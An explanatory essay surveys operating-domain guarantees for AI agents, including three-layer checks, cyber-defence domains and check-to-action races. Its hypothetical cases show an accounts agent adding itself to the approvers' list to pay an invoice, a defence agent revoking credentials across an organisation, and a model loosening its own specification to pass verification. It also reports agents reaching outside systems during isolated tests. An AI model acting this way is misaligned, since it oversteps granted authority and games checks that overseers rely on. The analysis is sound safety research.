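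Suppose a company's accounts agent is allowed to write files, send messages and pay invoices of up to £1,000. It also maintains the list of managers who can approve larger payments. The company guarantees that no large payment goes out without a manager's approval, provided that everyone on the list is a manager. When a £50,000 invoice is overdue and the managers are away, the agent adds itself to the list and pays. Each action was allowed when the agent took it, but the payment was allowed only because the agent had changed the list. This is an assumption-breaking strategy, like that of the robot that parked in the maze, though the agent may only have been trying to finish its task.

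Other agents change the same records at the same time. *CoAgent* (2026) describes agents that share files, database tables and documents, each acting on what it has read so far. If one agent reads a supplier's account number and another then corrects it, the first will pay the old account. The car's engineers could put an upper bound on how far a pedestrian moves before the car stops, but a database record can change to any value instantly.

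In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had reached other organisations' systems during tests that were presumed to be isolated (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

### Three layers of guarantees

An agent's operating domain has to list more than places and weather. For agents that help run transport systems, *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) proposes adding the permitted actions, the versions of the model and its tools, the conditions of human supervision, and excluded cases.

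In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) build an operating domain into a chain of checks. They argue that no single check is enough, because the information needed to judge an agent's plan becomes available at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed, without disturbing anyone's rest.

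1. The user layer checks the plan against the instructions, the rules and ethical limits before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours.
2. The operational layer estimates the current state of the building and decides whether it is inside the operating domain. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dimly lit corridor.
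3. The functional layer controls the robot's movements, for instance with control barrier functions. It makes the robot wait when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer relies on the guarantee of the layer before it. The operational layer guarantees that the robot stays inside its domain, so leaving the domain counts as a failure. The domain covers the layout, the sensors, and circumstances such as the time of day. Bensalem and colleagues add two kinds of condition that driving domains usually lack: who has authority, and social norms such as privacy.

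The probability that the whole system is safe is the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the earlier layers having worked. If each is 99 per cent, the system is safe 97 per cent of the time. If the engineers have overestimated the second by four percentage points, the true figure is 93 per cent. Another of the paper's bounds adds back the chance that each pair of layers fails together, and can be too optimistic. If a single fault in the language model makes all three layers fail on the same 1 per cent of tasks, the bound gives 100 per cent, but the true figure is 99 per cent.

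Bensalem and colleagues have sketched this architecture but not tested it. They cite a benchmark on which none of sixteen agents scored above 60 per cent for safety, but accept that the result doesn't prove their argument. They also note that the probabilities are hard to estimate because each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so standard methods that assume independent samples don't apply. The architecture covers only single agents and doesn't check messages that one agent receives from another.

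### An operating domain for cyber defence

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts the operating domain to agents that defend computer networks. Such an agent may cut an infected machine off from the network before a person has looked at it. The agent's domain is a set of permitted combinations of four things, and the table shows one organisation's choices.

| Part of the domain | Permitted | Excluded |
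|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines outside production, isolated accounts | Customer-facing services, production accounts |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation |

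The agent also works in one of four states: it only advises, it takes actions that staff can quickly undo, it takes high-impact actions that staff review afterwards, or it halts. Kang and colleagues want organisations to use their logs to estimate the probability that a qualified person could override the agent in time.

Kang and colleagues give an example in which an agent mistakes an approved migration for ransomware. The migration renames files in bulk on a critical server, as ransomware does when it encrypts them. The agent isolates the server, ends its users' sessions and freezes an account that a customer-facing service needs. These actions interrupt the service. The domain should have excluded the migration period, but nobody had told the agent about the migration. Kang and colleagues recommend that the agent give advice but take no action when it lacks information about planned changes,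 and that it require two independent signs of ransomware before isolating anything.

An attacker who deletes the change calendar could therefore limit the agent to giving advice while real ransomware spreads. A severe ransomware alert, together with recent proof that the system's software is intact, may also temporarily widen the domain and let the agent isolate production machines. An attacker who fakes the alert could then use the defence to shut down the service. Kang and colleagues recognise that attackers will target the logs and safeguards, and require records that the agent can't rewrite. Those records help investigators afterwards but don't prevent the false alarm.

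The second example is an agent with too much authority. After maintenance, a clock drifts and one-time login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and revokes credentials across the whole organisation. The proposed remedy is to remove that power from the agent and require two people to approve any similar action.

Kang and colleagues worked through both incidents on paper. They describe the results as illustrations of how an audit would go, not as measurements from a working security centre.

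### Between the check and the action

Suppose the accounts agent wants to pay £700 from an account that holds £1,000, and the rule is that the account must not be overdrawn. The check passes, but before the payment goes out, another agent pays £500 from the same account. The first payment then overdraws it by £200. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for agents built on language models.

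Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, proves that no check made beforehand can rule this out. He calls a system "split" if it decides and acts in separate steps, and "atomic" if it does both in one step that nothing can interrupt. The proof constructs a run of the split system:

1. The system checks an action and records that it is allowed.
2. Another agent changes the state so that the action is now forbidden.
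3. The system carries out the action because its record still says "allowed".

An atomic system can't produce this run. It acts either before the change, when the action is allowed, or after it, when the check refuses. Checking again just before acting only shortens the gap, and so does giving the check more information. Referring the decision to a supervisor moves the gap, because a manager who approves the payment at noon knows the balance at noon. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

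- An outside event can make an allowed action forbidden. (As Fernandez writes it, the allowed action and the forbidden one could be different actions, but the proof needs them to be the same.)
- The system can't prevent, delay or reorder outside events.
- Outside events can happen at any moment between the decision and the action.
- The check can see the present state but not future ones.

Fernandez names two exceptions. The gap between check and action does no harm if nothing else acts at the same time, and it disappears if a lock or a database transaction covers both steps. He counts a system with such a lock as atomic, so the theorem nearly follows from his definitions. It is more useful as a test of existing tools. Several widely used access-control systems, including Amazon's, check permission in one step and act in another. He classes only his own Agent Control Protocol as fully atomic.

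In the theorem's worst case, if a relevant change happens during the gap once in 10,000 actions on average, an agent that takes 10,000 actions has a 63 per cent chance of carrying out at least one forbidden action. A safety margin can protect against such changes without a lock, as it does for a car that keeps enough distance to stop on ice. If other agents can spend at most £500 between the check and the payment, the check only needs to require that £500 would remain after the payment. No event in the gap can then make an allowed payment forbidden, so the theorem's first assumption no longer holds. But the guarantee now depends on the £500 limit, which is also a domain condition.

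A company can lock its own ledger against changes, but it can't lock a website that someone else runs. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that use a web browser, where a page can change after the agent chooses what to click but before it clicks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, found only two papers devoted to such gaps between choice and action. One of them showed that the gap was common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites.

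Database engineers have long solved the problem inside a single database by grouping steps into transactions, and several proposals extend this to agents. *Cordon* (2026) holds back an agent's outside effects, such as emails, until it has validated the whole task, because it can't undo them afterwards. *Atomix* (2026) reports a test in which several agents had to work on the same resources at once. The test recorded no cycles of conflicting changes, so the agents could have produced the same result by working one after another.

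Atomix needs no changes to the tools as long as every call passes through its adapters. An agent that can also run its own commands might bypass the adapters, so this requirement is another domain condition the agent could break. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) notes that an agent's state is spread over its conversation, files, databases and outside services, which makes it hard for any one mechanism to cover all of it.

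Making each check atomic would not have stopped the accounts agent from paying the £50,000. Under Fernandez's definition, whether an action is allowed depends on the state when the agent acts, and by then the agent was on the list of approvers. To prevent this, engineers would have to examine which states a sequence of allowed actions can reach, as they do when they prove forward invariance for a car.

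### Learning a world model and verifying it again

The car's engineers write its braking equations once, but nobody can list in advance everything an agent will meet on an open network. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models as they work, while a verifier checks each model throughout. He suggests, for example, accepting a policy change only if the verifier can certify an improvement under every world model that fits the data so far.

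His example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Suppose it has made 3,000 trips through the main corridor and 30 through the shortcut, all without a collision. At 95 per cent confidence, the chance of a collision is at most about 0.1 per cent per trip in the corridor and about 10 per cent in the shortcut. If the limit is 0.1 per cent, the verifier rejects the shortcut, even if the robot's best model predicts it is safe. The robot then needs another way to gather evidence about the shortcut, such as supervised trips.

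The objection is that a certificate applies to one policy and one world model, so the proof must be redone after each update. Bensalem and colleagues make the same point about replacing an agent's language model, which requires engineers to estimate every layer's probability again from new runs. If each update needs 3,000 runs without a failure, certifying one takes six days at 500 runs a day. An agent that keeps notes for later tasks may change its behaviour with every note. *Safe AI* (2022) found it unclear how safety standards written for well-defined contexts could apply to systems that keep adapting.

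Delgrange partly addresses this by building world models from parts, so that agents can combine controllers a verifier has already checked. He acknowledges that verification can still become a bottleneck and that errors can grow as the model or the specification drifts. The old records can also mislead the verifier if warehouse workers stop watching for a robot that always stops for them, as pedestrians may with the car.

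In Delgrange's proposal, when a corridor is blocked, a language model revises the specification and writes a new program to serve as the world model, and the verifier checks the program against the specification. He suggests rewarding the language model when verification succeeds. A looser specification is easier to satisfy, so this reward could teach the model to loosen it, unless someone outside this process decides which requirements may change. His paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments with the full system.

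### Can anyone specify a domain for a general-purpose agent?

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that language-model agents repeatedly observe and act, as self-driving cars and chess engines do, but are general-purpose. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that general-purpose systems are much harder to assure. Developers can measure a narrow system's accuracy on a task fixed in advance, but there is no settled standard of correctness for open-ended outputs. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron and recommends simpler systems for many safety-critical uses.

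Ryan and McDermid (2024) write in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that an operating domain is based on human understanding of how conditions vary and what limitations to expect. Engineers have a century of experience with roads, but far less with agents that can open any website and follow any user's instructions.

One reply is that a domain doesn't need to list every situation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes such a list as impossible even for driving, where the domain sets boundaries instead. For an agent, the boundaries can be the tools it may use, the records it may change and how long it may run before a person checks its work.

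Another reply is to specify a domain for each use of a model instead of for the model itself. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use, with work on the dangers of a model in any context. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) applies the first approach to agents. It has developers give a general-purpose model a defined job and setting, with its own knowledge, a set of systems it may act on, and an approval step for its results.

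These replies work by giving up some of the agent's generality. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) designs its guardrails for single-domain agents rather than general-purpose ones. A company can list everything that an accounts agent with five tools may do. A list of tools gives little information about what an agent can do if it sees the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse, because those tools reach every program on the computer.

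Even a short list of tools limits only what the agent does itself. If the company takes away the accounts agent's power to edit the approvers' list, the agent can still message a manager to say the £50,000 payment is urgent and ask for approval. Sending messages is inside its operating domain, and whether the manager checks the invoice first depends on how much the manager has come to trust the agent. A guarantee about payments would therefore need a world model that includes the manager's trust, just as the guarantee for the car needed one that included pedestrians' trust.
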